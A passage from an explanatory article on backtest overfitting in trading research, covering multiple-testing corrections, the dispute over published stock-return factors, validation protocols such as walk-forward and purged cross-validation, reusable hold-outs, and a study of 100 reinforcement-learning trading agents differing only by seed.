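The Russell 2000 result has the best PBO of the four but the worst DSR, while the CSI 300 result has the reverse. Weak competing strategies may explain much of this. A simple momentum rule with a 20-day lookback gained 9% on the CSI 300 but lost 34% on the CSI 1000 and 57% on the Russell 2000. When competing strategies do that badly, a winner can easily stay above the median, which lowers PBO. They also spread out the Sharpe ratios, which raises the luck threshold and lowers the DSR. *Alpha-R1* attributes its low DSRs to having only one year of test data and a conservative count of trials. One year is short, but all four groups had the same year,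 so it can't explain the differences between them.

Researchers still rarely report either number. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on language models and found no PBO or DSR calculation in any of them. Readers can't calculate PBO themselves from the average results that such studies publish, because CSCV needs every configuration's returns for each date.

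## Hundreds of published stock-return predictors and the dispute over correcting for them

For more than half a century, academics have searched for variables that predict stock returns, and most of the failed attempts were never published. A typical study ranks stocks by a variable such as earnings relative to price, then simulates buying the top tenth and betting against the bottom tenth. If the average return is far enough from zero, the researcher publishes the variable as a new predictor, or "factor".

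Researchers use the t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error, to judge whether a strategy's average return is far enough from zero. Over y years, it is roughly the annualised Sharpe ratio times √y. The usual cut-off is 1.96, because a strategy whose true average return is zero has a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 factors in 313 articles. Researchers had found about one factor a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year in the decade before the count. Harvey and colleagues argued that after so many attempts, a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3. They also wrote that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false, a claim other researchers have disputed ever since.

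### Three corrections on six p-values

A p-value is the chance that a worthless strategy would have a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, show how three standard corrections work on six p-values, one for each strategy. Five of the p-values are below 5%, so those five strategies would pass if each were the only one tried.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli (BHY) |
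|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.147 |
| Number that pass at 5% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, and if an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, Holm raises it to match. The fourth value is therefore 0.051 instead of 3 × 0.0135, or 0.041. Both methods limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false discovery, but Holm never passes fewer strategies than Bonferroni.

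BHY limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. Working down from the largest p-value, it multiplies the i-th smallest by 6/i and by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6, or 2.45, and caps each adjusted value at the one for the next larger p-value. The fourth smallest becomes 0.0135 × 6/4 × 2.45 = 0.0496, and the cap gives the three smaller ones the same value. The factor of 2.45 ensures that the limit on the false discovery rate holds however the tests are correlated. The earlier Benjamini–Hochberg method omits this factor and is valid if the tests are independent or positively correlated.

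The BHY figures in the table follow from the rejection rule in the 2016 paper. Harvey and Liu give 0.06 for the last two rows because their formula leaves the largest p-value unadjusted. The same four strategies pass under both calculations.

Harvey and Liu think family-wise control suits a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe. They recommend BHY for finance, where an asset manager who funds many strategies can tolerate a few bad ones.

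### Allowing for unpublished tests

Applied to the published factors alone, Bonferroni gives a t-statistic cut-off of 3.78 for 2012. BHY gives 2.78 for a false discovery rate of 5% and 3.39 for 1%. These figures assume that the sample includes every factor anyone tried. Harvey and colleagues inferred the full distribution of t-statistics from the published ones and estimated that 71% of tried factors were missing. Adding simulated results for the missing factors raised the Bonferroni cut-off to 4.01 and the BHY cut-offs to 3.18 and 3.68, respectively.

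They also built a model that allows for correlation. It assumes that each factor has a true average return that is either zero or a positive number drawn from an exponential distribution, so large returns are rarer than small ones. It also assumes that every result with a t-statistic above 2.57 gets published, but only half of those between 1.96 and 2.57 do. They then looked for the settings that best reproduced the number and spread of published t-statistics.

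The best fit had a correlation of 0.2 between factors and implied that researchers had tried about 1,378 factors, of which 44% were worthless. In that model, a 1% false discovery rate requires a t-statistic of 2.95, close to the recommended 3. A 5% false discovery rate requires only 2.27, and a 5% family-wise error rate requires 3.91. The recommended threshold therefore depends heavily on choosing a false discovery rate of 1% instead of 5%.

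### Why the Sharpe ratio haircut is not a flat 50%

Harvey and Liu also convert adjusted p-values back into Sharpe ratios. In one example, the best of 200 independent strategies has an annual ratio of 0.75 over 20 years.

1. The t-statistic is 0.75 × √20, or 3.35, which has a p-value of 0.0008.
2. The chance that at least one of 200 worthless strategies does as well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^200, or about 0.15.
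3. For a strategy tested alone, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.44.
4. Dividing by √20 gives an adjusted ratio of 0.32, which is 57% lower than the original.

Harvey and Liu call this reduction the haircut. They consider it a serious mistake to cut every backtested Sharpe ratio by 50%, as investors commonly do. They use three well-known strategies to show how much the right haircut varies.

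| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut, 10 tests | 50 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy stocks with high earnings relative to price | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Buy recent winners | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Buy stocks that move less than the market | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The haircut shrinks as the t-statistic rises because the tail of the normal distribution falls faster further out. Multiplying a small p-value by N lowers the t-statistic by about ln(N)/t. With 50 tests, that is about 1.3 for the first strategy, almost half of its t-statistic, but only 0.5 for the third. The t-statistic depends on record length as well as the Sharpe ratio. The third strategy's Sharpe ratio is only slightly higher than the second's, but its t-statistic implies about 87 years of data, compared with 49 for the second.

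The adjusted ratio is the one that would be equally convincing if no other strategies had been tried, not an estimate of what the strategy will earn. Shrinkage does give such an estimate. If true ratios are normally distributed around zero and all records are equally long, shrinkage cuts every ratio by the same percentage. The old rule of cutting ratios by 50% would be right if skill and luck varied by the same amount across the pool of strategies.

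### Are most of the findings false?

The sceptics can point to the many published factors that fail stricter tests. Harvey and colleagues found that, of 296 published factors that had passed the usual cut-off, 158 failed under the Bonferroni correction, 142 under Holm, and 80 under BHY at 5%. They thought even these counts were lenient because they had covered only leading journals and some working papers. Finance journals rarely publish replications, so mistakes can survive for decades. Researchers also keep searching the same limited history of stock returns, at ever lower cost and after others have taken the obvious ideas. Hou, Xue and Zhang later found that most of the anomalies they tested failed to replicate.

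Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, replies that failing a strict test doesn't make a factor false. Under the 2016 model, about 612 of 1,378 factors (44%) are worthless, and 5% of those, or 31, should pass the usual cut-off by luck. That is only about 9% of the 353 significant factors to which the model was fitted. The 158 failures include every factor that a very cautious test can't confirm, many of which the model treats as real.

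That 9% depends on how many failures went unpublished. Harvey and colleagues also ran a version that assumes only a third of results with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 get published. It implies about 2,700 attempts, 72% of them worthless, and the same arithmetic puts the share of false factors at about a quarter. The share exceeds half only if the correlation between factors is also around 0.8, and Harvey and colleagues estimate that it is near 0.2.

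Chen avoids modelling unpublished work by using a deliberately mindless search as the worst case. The share of false findings can't be more than

5% / (share of all tried strategies with a t-statistic beyond 2)

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann had built 29,000 strategies from ratios of accounting variables, with no theory behind them, and 33% had t-statistics beyond 2. If researchers with theories do at least as well, at most 15% of their findings are false. Chen lowers this bound to about 9% by looking at the t-statistics near zero. If all 29,000 were worthless, 38% would have t-statistics within 0.5 of zero, but only 21.5% do, so at most 56% can be worthless.

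The result is weaker for strategies investors could use on a large scale. Those figures give every stock equal weight, so small companies that are expensive to trade count as much as large ones. With stocks weighted by company size, only 11% of the mined strategies have t-statistics beyond 2, and the tighter bound rises to 41%. Chen also cites evidence that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs.

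In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) rebuilt 207 published predictors and found that their t-statistics matched the originals on average. They explain Hou and colleagues' high failure rate by noting that only about 26% of the strategies in that study had been clearly significant in the original papers. Of the rebuilt predictors, 74 had t-statistics above 4, and 26 of those were above 6. A worthless strategy exceeds 4 about once in 16,000 tries and 6 about once in 500 million, so no plausible number of unpublished failures could account for these results.

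Chen and Zimmermann prefer to shrink the published results instead of raising the threshold. In their simplest model, true returns have a standard deviation of about 3 standard errors. The usual shrinkage formula then multiplies each t-statistic by 9/(9 + 1), a cut of 10%. More elaborate models, including the one from 2016, imply cuts of 10–15%. They limit this conclusion to predictors that compare one stock with another. Studies that try to predict the whole market's return replicate poorly, often with p-values above 5%.

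Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2021), in *Is There A Replication Crisis In Finance?*, also find that most factors replicate, and that they work in new data from 93 countries. Their first draft put the replication rate at 84.9% of 153 factors, according to LeCompte's *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability*. Jensen and colleagues group the factors into 13 themes and estimate them jointly, so a factor becomes more believable if related ones also earned money. On their estimates, the large number of factors strengthens the evidence, whereas a Bonferroni correction treats each additional factor as one more chance to be lucky, which makes the others less convincing.

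The evidence favours this side on whether most published factors had true average returns above zero, but it doesn't justify a low threshold for the next factor, which may come from a much larger and less careful search.

### Returns after publication

McLean and Pontiff measured the returns of 97 predictors after the original studies' data ended. Chen and Zimmermann report that returns were 26% lower between then and publication, and about 50% lower after publication. Sceptics can read the fall as evidence of luck in the original results, while defenders can point out that about half of the return survived.

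The effect of luck should disappear when the original data end, so luck can explain the first fall but not the second. Chen and Zimmermann therefore treat 26% as the most that luck could explain. The true figure might be lower, because some investors may have read early drafts and traded on them. It might be higher, because the period before publication averaged only about four years and the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Harvey and colleagues add that McLean and Pontiff dropped 12 predictors because they couldn't reproduce the original results. If those 12 are counted as falling by 100%, the average fall becomes about 35%.

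Suppose a predictor earned 1% a month in the original data, 0.74% between the end of that data and publication, and 0.50% after publication. Luck in the original data might explain the whole first drop of 0.26 points, and competition among investors the second drop of 0.24. Or luck might explain only 0.10 points of the first drop, with investors who read the paper early competing away the other 0.16. Both accounts fit the returns equally well. The second drop might not be due to competition, since a general decline in such profits over the same years would look the same.

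An investor estimating next year's return can use 0.50% under either account. The split matters more for judging corrections, because thresholds and shrinkage correct only for luck. Even a perfect correction applied on the day of publication would have given 0.74% in the first case and 0.90% in the second, both too high.

### Which threshold applies now

In *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) return to the original question. Their method gives a lower bound on the valid threshold without assuming how many tests people have run, and they conclude that researchers should require a t-statistic of at least 3.0. They also recommend reporting the local false discovery rate, the probability that a factor with a particular t-statistic is worthless.

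The local rate helps explain how both sides can be partly right. In the 2016 model with a correlation of 0.2, about 9% of all factors beyond the usual cut-off are false. However, a factor with a t-statistic of exactly 2 has about a 30% chance of being false, and one at exactly 3 has about a 5% chance. Most published factors can therefore be real even though one that barely passes has a substantial chance of being false. On these numbers, a threshold near 3 is sensible for a new factor, but little can be inferred from it about the share of old factors that are false.

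Other recent work addresses whether a profit is new, which is a separate question from whether it was luck. Researchers often call a factor a discovery if no combination of established factors can reproduce its average return. Chib, Xiao and Zhao (2025), in *Factors or Fake?*, object that this assumes the true model of returns is known. They reverse the test, so that a discovery is a strategy whose returns a given set of factors does explain. They use a Bayesian method to control the expected false discovery rate.

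### Tests that use every candidate's returns

The corrections for published factors start from a single t-statistic per factor, because papers seldom supply more. A researcher who has every candidate's returns can also measure how correlated the candidates' chance results are. The econometrician Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, accounts for this correlation by resampling the returns, and tests whether the best candidate beats a benchmark, such as holding an index, by more than chance would explain.

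1. Calculate each candidate's average daily return above the benchmark, and note the highest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing random blocks of consecutive days from the record until it is as long as the original. Use the same days for every candidate, which preserves the correlations between them.
3. Calculate each candidate's average in the artificial history and subtract its original average. This makes every candidate worthless on average but keeps the luck. Note the highest result.
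4. Repeat at least a thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the highest result is at least as large as the original one.

For 100 independent worthless strategies, the best t-statistic stays below about 3.3 in 95% of searches. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, that level drops to about 2.4, because the strategies have most of their random variation in common. The Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 3.3 in both cases.

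The Reality Check has two weaknesses. It compares raw averages, so the most volatile candidates largely determine the threshold for passing. Step 3 also raises terrible candidates to the level of the benchmark, which gives them a chance of winning they never had. Adding bad strategies to the search therefore makes the test stricter, as it does with the deflated Sharpe ratio.

Peter Reinhard Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability (SPA) addresses both. It divides each candidate's average by its standard error, so volatility no longer gives an advantage. If a candidate is more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the benchmark, where n is the number of days, the test leaves its losses in place in step 3. With five years of daily returns, that limit is about 2 standard errors. In the earlier search where 50 strategies had true Sharpe ratios of −1.1, about two thirds would fall below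 it and hardly affect the result.

Both tests show only whether at least one candidate beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise test, also from 2005, identifies which ones do.

1. Calculate a t-statistic for every candidate.
2. Use resampling to find the level that the highest t-statistic would exceed only 5% of the time if every candidate were worthless.
3. Accept all the candidates above that level.
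4. Remove them and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the rest. The level falls because fewer candidates remain.
5. Stop when a round accepts nobody new.

This works like Holm's method but accounts for correlation, and also limits the family-wise error rate, at least approximately in large samples. *Lucky Factors* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) proposes another factor-selection method that allows for correlation across candidates and over time.

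Researchers who use resampling must still choose how strict to be. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto applied a related method to about two million mined strategies and recommended a t-statistic cutoff of 4. Their version allows no more than a 5% chance that over 5% of the discoveries are false, a standard that Chen and Zimmermann consider extremely conservative.

### Testing a set of trained agents

A developer who has trained 100 trading agents can save every agent's daily returns, including those of the poor performers. Agents trained with one algorithm on the same prices often hold similar positions, so Bonferroni and Holm would be too strict. The Romano–Wolf test suits this case best, with Hansen's treatment of poor performers if some settings failed badly. It identifies which agents, if any, beat a benchmark such as buying and holding the same assets. Controlling the family-wise error rate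 makes sense when only one or two agents will trade, but a firm that spreads its money over dozens could control the false discovery rate instead.

Shrinkage is more useful for deciding how much to bet, but the developer has to estimate it from the agents' own results. The 10% cut for published factors comes from decades of data. If a typical factor has a 36-year record, a standard deviation of 3 standard errors equals a spread of 0.5 in true annual Sharpe ratios. If agents have the same spread of skill but only a one-year test, the variance due to skill is 0.25 and the variance due to luck is 1, so the right cut is 80%. A t-statistic of 3 is also much harder to reach in one year, because it requires an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.

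The returns used in the test must come from a period that played no part in training. The Reality Check and its successors correct for choosing among the listed candidates, and assume that nobody fitted those candidates to the data being resampled. The list doesn't include the weights rejected during training, so a test on training returns would correct for choosing among the 100 finished agents but miss the much larger search that produced each of them.

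## Held-out data and how repeated use wears it out

A developer can avoid most selection bias by choosing a strategy without looking at part of the record, then scoring only the chosen strategy on that part. The luck that helped the strategy win the search doesn't carry over to data the search didn't use, so the new score is right on average. This works only while the data stay unused, which means either training on less data or waiting for new data.

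### One test period

In the simplest protocol, the developer designs the strategy on the earlier years of the record and tests it on the later ones. The textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* calls this a vanilla backtest. This single hold-out protects against patterns that exist only in the training years, including any that a trained agent has memorised.

Held-out data provides a weak test. If the last two years of a ten-year record are held out, the standard error of the test Sharpe ratio is 0.71, so a strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.4 to be two standard errors above zero. Two years may also contain only one kind of market.

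### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward testing gets more test data from the same record. The developer trains on one period, tests on the next, moves both periods forward and repeats, then joins the test results into one series. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Pardo with pioneering the method in 1992 and describes it as the industry standard.

*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to trade without betting on the overall market. It uses 22 rounds, each with 36 months of training, six months of validation for early stopping and model selection, and six months of testing. Together the tests cover 2014 to 2024, so the Sharpe ratio of the joined series has a standard error of about 0.30, compared with 1.41 for a single six-month test. But each round retrains the agent, so the joined series measures the performance of the training procedure rather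 than of any single agent.

Separate rounds can also show whether a profit was steady. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested a strategy that bets on the gap between PepsiCo's and Coca-Cola's share prices returning to normal. In each of three rounds, it re-optimised the trading thresholds on two years of data and tested them on the following year. The test Sharpe ratios were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50, and the strategy made 12 trades in the first test year and one in each of the others. One-year ratios are so noisy that a spread at least this wide would occur about 13% of the time if the true ratio never changed, so the decline does not establish that the strategy stopped working.

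The cost of walk-forward testing is that early rounds have little training data. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that the trade-off is unavoidable. Let α be the smallest share of the record used for training in any round, and β the share covered by tests. If training data must always come before test data, then

α + β ≤ 1

With ten years of data, testing on the last six leaves at most four years of training data for the first round. Li also shows that walk-forward testing with an expanding training period reaches this limit, so no other method that trains only on past data can offer both a longer test period and more training data in the first round.

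### Why ordinary k-fold validation leaks

K-fold cross-validation avoids this limit by training on data from both before and after each test block. With five folds, every round trains on 80% of the record, and the five test blocks together cover all of it. But the training days can contain information about the outcomes of nearby test days.

Suppose a model predicts, at the end of each day, the return over the next five days. That future return is the day's label, the outcome the model learns to predict. The label for day 9 covers the returns on days 10 to 14. In a 20-day record with five folds, the third fold tests on days 9–12:

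| Days | Returns their labels cover | Ordinary k-fold | With purging and a two-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2–9 | Train | Train |
| 5–8 | 6–13 | Train | Removed by purging |
| 9–12 | 10–17 | Test | Test |
| 13–16 | 14–21 | Train | Removed by purging |
| 17–18 | 18–23 | Train | Removed by the embargo |
| 19–20 | 20–25 | Train | Train |

The label for day 8 covers days 9 to 13, so it shares four of its five daily returns with the label for day 9. Even if daily returns are random, the two labels have a correlation of 0.8. Slow-moving inputs, such as 60-day momentum, are also nearly identical on both days. A flexible model trained on day 8 can therefore repeat that day's label as its prediction for day 9.

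Purging removes every training day whose label overlaps in time with a test label. An embargo also removes training days just after the test block, in case events from the test period still affect them.

Li measured the leak on pure noise, where the correlation between predictions and outcomes should be zero. Five-fold validation with shuffled days, where most test days have training days right beside them, gave a correlation of 0.32. Folds of consecutive days used just as much future data but gave 0.004, because they leak only at their edges. In a middle block of 200 test days with five-day labels, only eight days have labels that overlap with training labels. With 60-day labels, 118 would, so purging matters much more for slow strategies.

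Walk-forward tests can also need a gap between the training and testing periods. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) leaves one because some strategies hold positions across the boundary, and their inputs may use data from the training period. It keeps the gap the same in every round so that nobody can tune it to the results.

Purging and embargoes don't restore time order. Li's general version of the limit is α + β ≤ 1 + Λ, where Λ is the largest share of the record, in any round, that is training data from after the first test day. Five-fold validation has α = 0.8 and β = 1, so Λ must be at least 0.8. A wide enough embargo makes this future data nearly harmless if the market's behaviour is stable and its memory is short. If the market changes, an agent trained on 2020–2025 and tested on 2019 has an advantage that no trader had in 2019.

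### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) holds out several blocks of data at a time. With six blocks and two held out, there are 15 ways to choose the test blocks. The developer trains a new model for each choice, with purging and an embargo, whereas CSCV only re-scores existing returns. Each block is in the test set five times, so the results can be arranged into five complete test histories.

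If the five histories give very different Sharpe ratios, the strategy depends heavily on which years the developer fitted it to. But all five cover the same market years and share whatever luck those years contained, so for a ten-year record the standard error from market luck is still about 0.32, however many histories the developer builds.

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared the methods on synthetic markets, whose prices included jumps, changing volatility and switches between regimes. CPCV had the lowest probability of backtest overfitting and the best deflated Sharpe ratio statistics. Walk-forward testing was the worst at preventing false discoveries, and purged k-fold did about as well as ordinary k-fold.

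The result may not carry over to real markets. In a simulated market that keeps returning to the same few regimes, training on past data has little advantage over training on future data, so the main objection to CPCV hardly applies. When the process drifts slowly, methods that test only on data later than the training data can estimate future error better than ordinary cross-validation. A developer could reasonably use CPCV to compare designs and a walk-forward test to estimate what the chosen design would have earned.

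### Pre-registration

None of these methods stops a researcher from repeating the whole procedure with a different strategy. Pre-registration addresses this by fixing the strategy, the data and the pass mark in a dated document before anyone sees a result. Gençay notes that a single pre-registered strategy counts as one trial, so the luck threshold falls to zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio becomes the ordinary PSR.

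Gençay ran this test on a personal trading system for gold. The system gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, its development period. From 2017 to 2025 it lost 13%, while simply holding gold returned 257%.

The lower bar is fair only if the researcher hasn't already searched the same history. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) wrote their protocol before downloading any prices, but they acknowledge that the market history was already available and that they didn't register the protocol externally. The availability matters because anyone who designs a strategy today knows that markets crashed in March 2020, even if their program has never loaded that month's prices. Chan and Lee write that independent evidence would come from a period kept outside development or from future data.

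### Trading forward in time

The strongest protocol is to freeze the strategy and then test it on new prices as they arrive. Nobody can fit a strategy to prices that don't exist yet, and no simulation error can leak them. Gençay planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the design data and 51.5 on the four held-out years, because the held-out simulation contained the same leak. In live trading, it would have had no future prices to use.

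In the largest study of this kind, *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where users wrote and backtested such algorithms. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after its development. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16.

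That figure alone doesn't prove overfitting. A Sharpe ratio over six months has a standard error of 1.41. If true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, they would explain only about 4% of the variation in six-month results, and a five-year backtest without overfitting would explain about 1%.

The stronger evidence is that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but six months of noise would not. Wiecki and colleagues also found that volatility, the largest fall from a peak and whether the strategy was hedged were more useful predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model combining many such features explained 17% of the variation among strategies it hadn't seen. Some of that accuracy may come from learning which styles did well in those six months.

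Alpha Architect (2018) describes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live trading than in the backtest, a larger fall than for academic predictors, which lost about half their return after publication. Selection bias probably explains part of the banks' larger fall, because they decide which strategies to promote after seeing the backtests.

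Even with forward trading, a firm can choose which record to show. For example, it can start 20 funds, wait a year, close 19 and advertise the one that remains.

### Twenty agents and one test year

The same thing can happen on a historical hold-out without anyone breaking the rules against training on the test data or testing an agent twice. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents on data up to the end of 2024, scores each one once on 2025 and publishes the best.

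If all 20 agents are worthless and their returns are independent, the best one's Sharpe ratio will average about 1.9, which is the luck threshold for 20 trials and one year. An agent with that ratio would look significant at the 5% level if it were the only one tested. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes that test by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The test year has become in-sample data because the developer used it to choose the agent.

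Agents with some skill have the same problem. If their true Sharpe ratios average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the published ratio will average about 2.45, while the winner's true ratio will average about 0.66. The developer therefore publishes an extraordinary ratio for an agent that is only slightly better than average.

Suppose a developer uses 2024 as a validation year to choose the agent, then scores only that agent on 2025. The average test score would be 0.66, equal to the agent's true ratio. Choosing on both years together would raise the winner's true ratio to about 0.72 but leave no unused data to measure it with. Holding out 2025 therefore sacrifices a little performance for an unbiased score, which still has a standard error of 1.

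### Building a strategy from test results

A hold-out wears out faster when the developer uses earlier test results to design the next strategy. Suppose all 20 agents are worthless, and the developer keeps the ones that made money in the test year and combines them in equal amounts. About ten will remain, with an average test Sharpe ratio of 0.8. Because their returns are independent, combining ten multiplies the ratio by √10, so the portfolio has a test ratio of about 2.5 even though its true ratio is zero.

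With 100 agents, the same method gives a test ratio of about 5.6, compared with about 2.5 for the best single agent. The usual luck threshold assumes that no trial was built from the results of others. Counting the portfolio as the 101st trial would barely raise the threshold, and the portfolio would pass easily.

Most developers do something less extreme. They test an agent, see that it lost money in a crash, add a volatility rule and test again. Each round passes a little information about the test period into the design. This information can also pass between teams when researchers adopt a method because a paper reported good results for the same test years.

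### The reusable hold-out and the Ladder

Researchers in adaptive data analysis, the study of statistics when each question depends on earlier answers, have designed hold-outs that release less information. Dwork and colleagues' reusable hold-out (2015) puts a program between the analyst and the data. For each question, such as a strategy's average return, the program follows these steps:

1. It calculates the answer on both the training data and the hold-out.
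2. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hold-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the training answers roughly match the hold-out, the analyst learns almost nothing about the hold-out and so can't fit anything to it. Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with 10,000 variables, none of which could predict the outcome. An analyst who used an ordinary hold-out to help choose 500 variables got an apparent accuracy of 63%. The reusable hold-out correctly showed about 50%.

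Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder (2015) for competitions in which entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reveals a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the best so far by more than that step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. The developer with 100 worthless agents couldn't build the portfolio under this rule, because the leaderboard would rarely show which agents had made money. Gençay's later work on automated strategy searches uses a version of the Ladder to limit the information available to the program that criticises each strategy.

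Short financial records make both methods much less useful. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an image classifier's accuracy is at most half a percentage point, so a leaderboard can hide noise of that size and still show real improvements. With one year of test data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 1, which is larger than most real differences between trading agents.

The Ladder limits how much entrants can learn from their scores, but the best score can still be due to luck. If the Ladder starts from zero with a step of 1 and 20 independent worthless agents enter, at least one will beat the first step 97% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require a step of 2.8, which would hide almost every real improvement.

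The reusable hold-out is also harder to use with trained agents. An agent usually does much better on its training data than on new data, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. Comparing the hold-out with a validation year instead would help, but two unbiased one-year Sharpe ratios for the same agent differ by more than 1 about 48% of the time. A threshold of 1 would waste the budget on noise, and a much higher one would miss most overfitted agents. The theory also assumes observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, which market returns are not.

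### How many years a test needs

All these protocols face the same limit on how much a short record can show. Since the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times √years, a true ratio of 0.6 gives an expected t-statistic of 2 when

0.6 × √years = 2

years = (2/0.6)² = 11.1

Even then, the measured t-statistic will fall below 2 by chance about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the expected t-statistic must be about 2.84, which doubles the years required.

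| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of t > 2 | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

Gençay's nine-year test of strategies on 39 exchange-traded funds shows that a profit can be weak evidence that a strategy works. A trend-following strategy, one of the best-documented approaches in finance, gained 55% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 and a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A strategy with random portfolio weights gained 23% but had a higher Sharpe ratio, 0.55.

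A test period must be longer when several agents share it. If 20 independent agents share one, keeping the chance of a false winner to 5% requires a t-statistic of about 2.8. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would then need about 22 years for an even chance of passing.

More independent bets shorten the wait because they raise the Sharpe ratio. If a strategy has a true ratio of 0.6 in each of four unrelated markets, trading all four raises the ratio to 1.2 and cuts the wait from 11 years to less than three. Gençay makes the same point about high-frequency firms, which can gather enough evidence in months because they make thousands of trades a day.

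## One hundred agents trained the same way

Lin and colleagues trained 100 trading agents with the same data, code and settings, changing only the seed, and reported how all of them did. This lets readers see how much results vary between lucky and unlucky training runs, which they couldn't tell from a single agent.

### The reward, the data and the benchmark

Each agent picks from 103 Taiwanese stocks. Every day it receives 70 numbers per stock for each of the past 20 days and gives every stock a weight. The simulation keeps the 15 largest weights, scales them so they add up to 100%, and makes the trades. The agent can't hold cash, so its return depends only on which stocks it holds and in what proportions.

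The reward for each day is

15 × [log(1 + portfolio return after costs) − log(1 + average return of all 103 stocks)]

The cost is 0.15% of the value of each purchase or sale. The agent can't affect the second term, although the term looks like a bonus for beating the market. Over any given period, it subtracts the same amount from every policy's total, so the policy with the highest reward is the one with the highest return after costs.

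Lin and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for 1,200 episodes on prices from 2016 to 2021. They validated them on data from 2022, when the market fell; 2023, when it rose sharply; and 2024, when it rose more gently. To choose a checkpoint, they averaged each agent's last three validation scores, which smooths out some noise. The test ran from 2 January 2025 to 9 July 2026. Their main benchmark was buy-and-hold, which returned 240%.

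### What the best of five would have looked like

Only 29 of the 100 agents beat buy-and-hold. The median agent returned 190%, about 50 percentage points less than buy-and-hold, but two agents returned 1,128% and 2,222%.

Suppose a researcher had trained five of these agents and reported the one with the best test return. The chance that at least one of the five beats buy-and-hold is 1 − 0.71^5, or 82%. The momentum rule from the same study returned 308%, more than 82 of the agents did, and the chance that at least one of the five beats it is 1 − 0.82^5, or 63%.

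| Agents trained | Chance that the best beats buy-and-hold | Chance that the best beats the momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 18% |
| 3 | 64% | 45% |
| 5 | 82% | 63% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% |

Reporting the median of the five would be much safer. It beats buy-and-hold only if at least three of the agents do, which happens about 15% of the time. The mean is less reliable because one extreme agent can dominate it. The agent that returned 2,222% and four typical ones would average 596%.

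The agents did badly even on the years they trained on. From 2016 to 2021, the median agent returned 116%. Holding all 103 stocks in equal amounts returned 349% before costs, and a typical portfolio of 15 stocks, picked at random and never traded, returned 377%. An agent that had memorised accidental patterns in the training data would have done very well in those years, so overfitting during training doesn't explain the poor test results. Lin and colleagues think PPO failed to optimise the reward. Selecting only the best agent could still have made the method look successful, because that agent made 22 times its starting money.

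### Random portfolios that trade as much

To measure how well the agents picked stocks, Lin and colleagues compared them with random portfolios. The comparison is fair only if the agents and the random portfolios have similar trading costs. Random portfolios replaced every day returned 30%, because costs took most of the gain, so nearly any agent would have looked skilled beside them.

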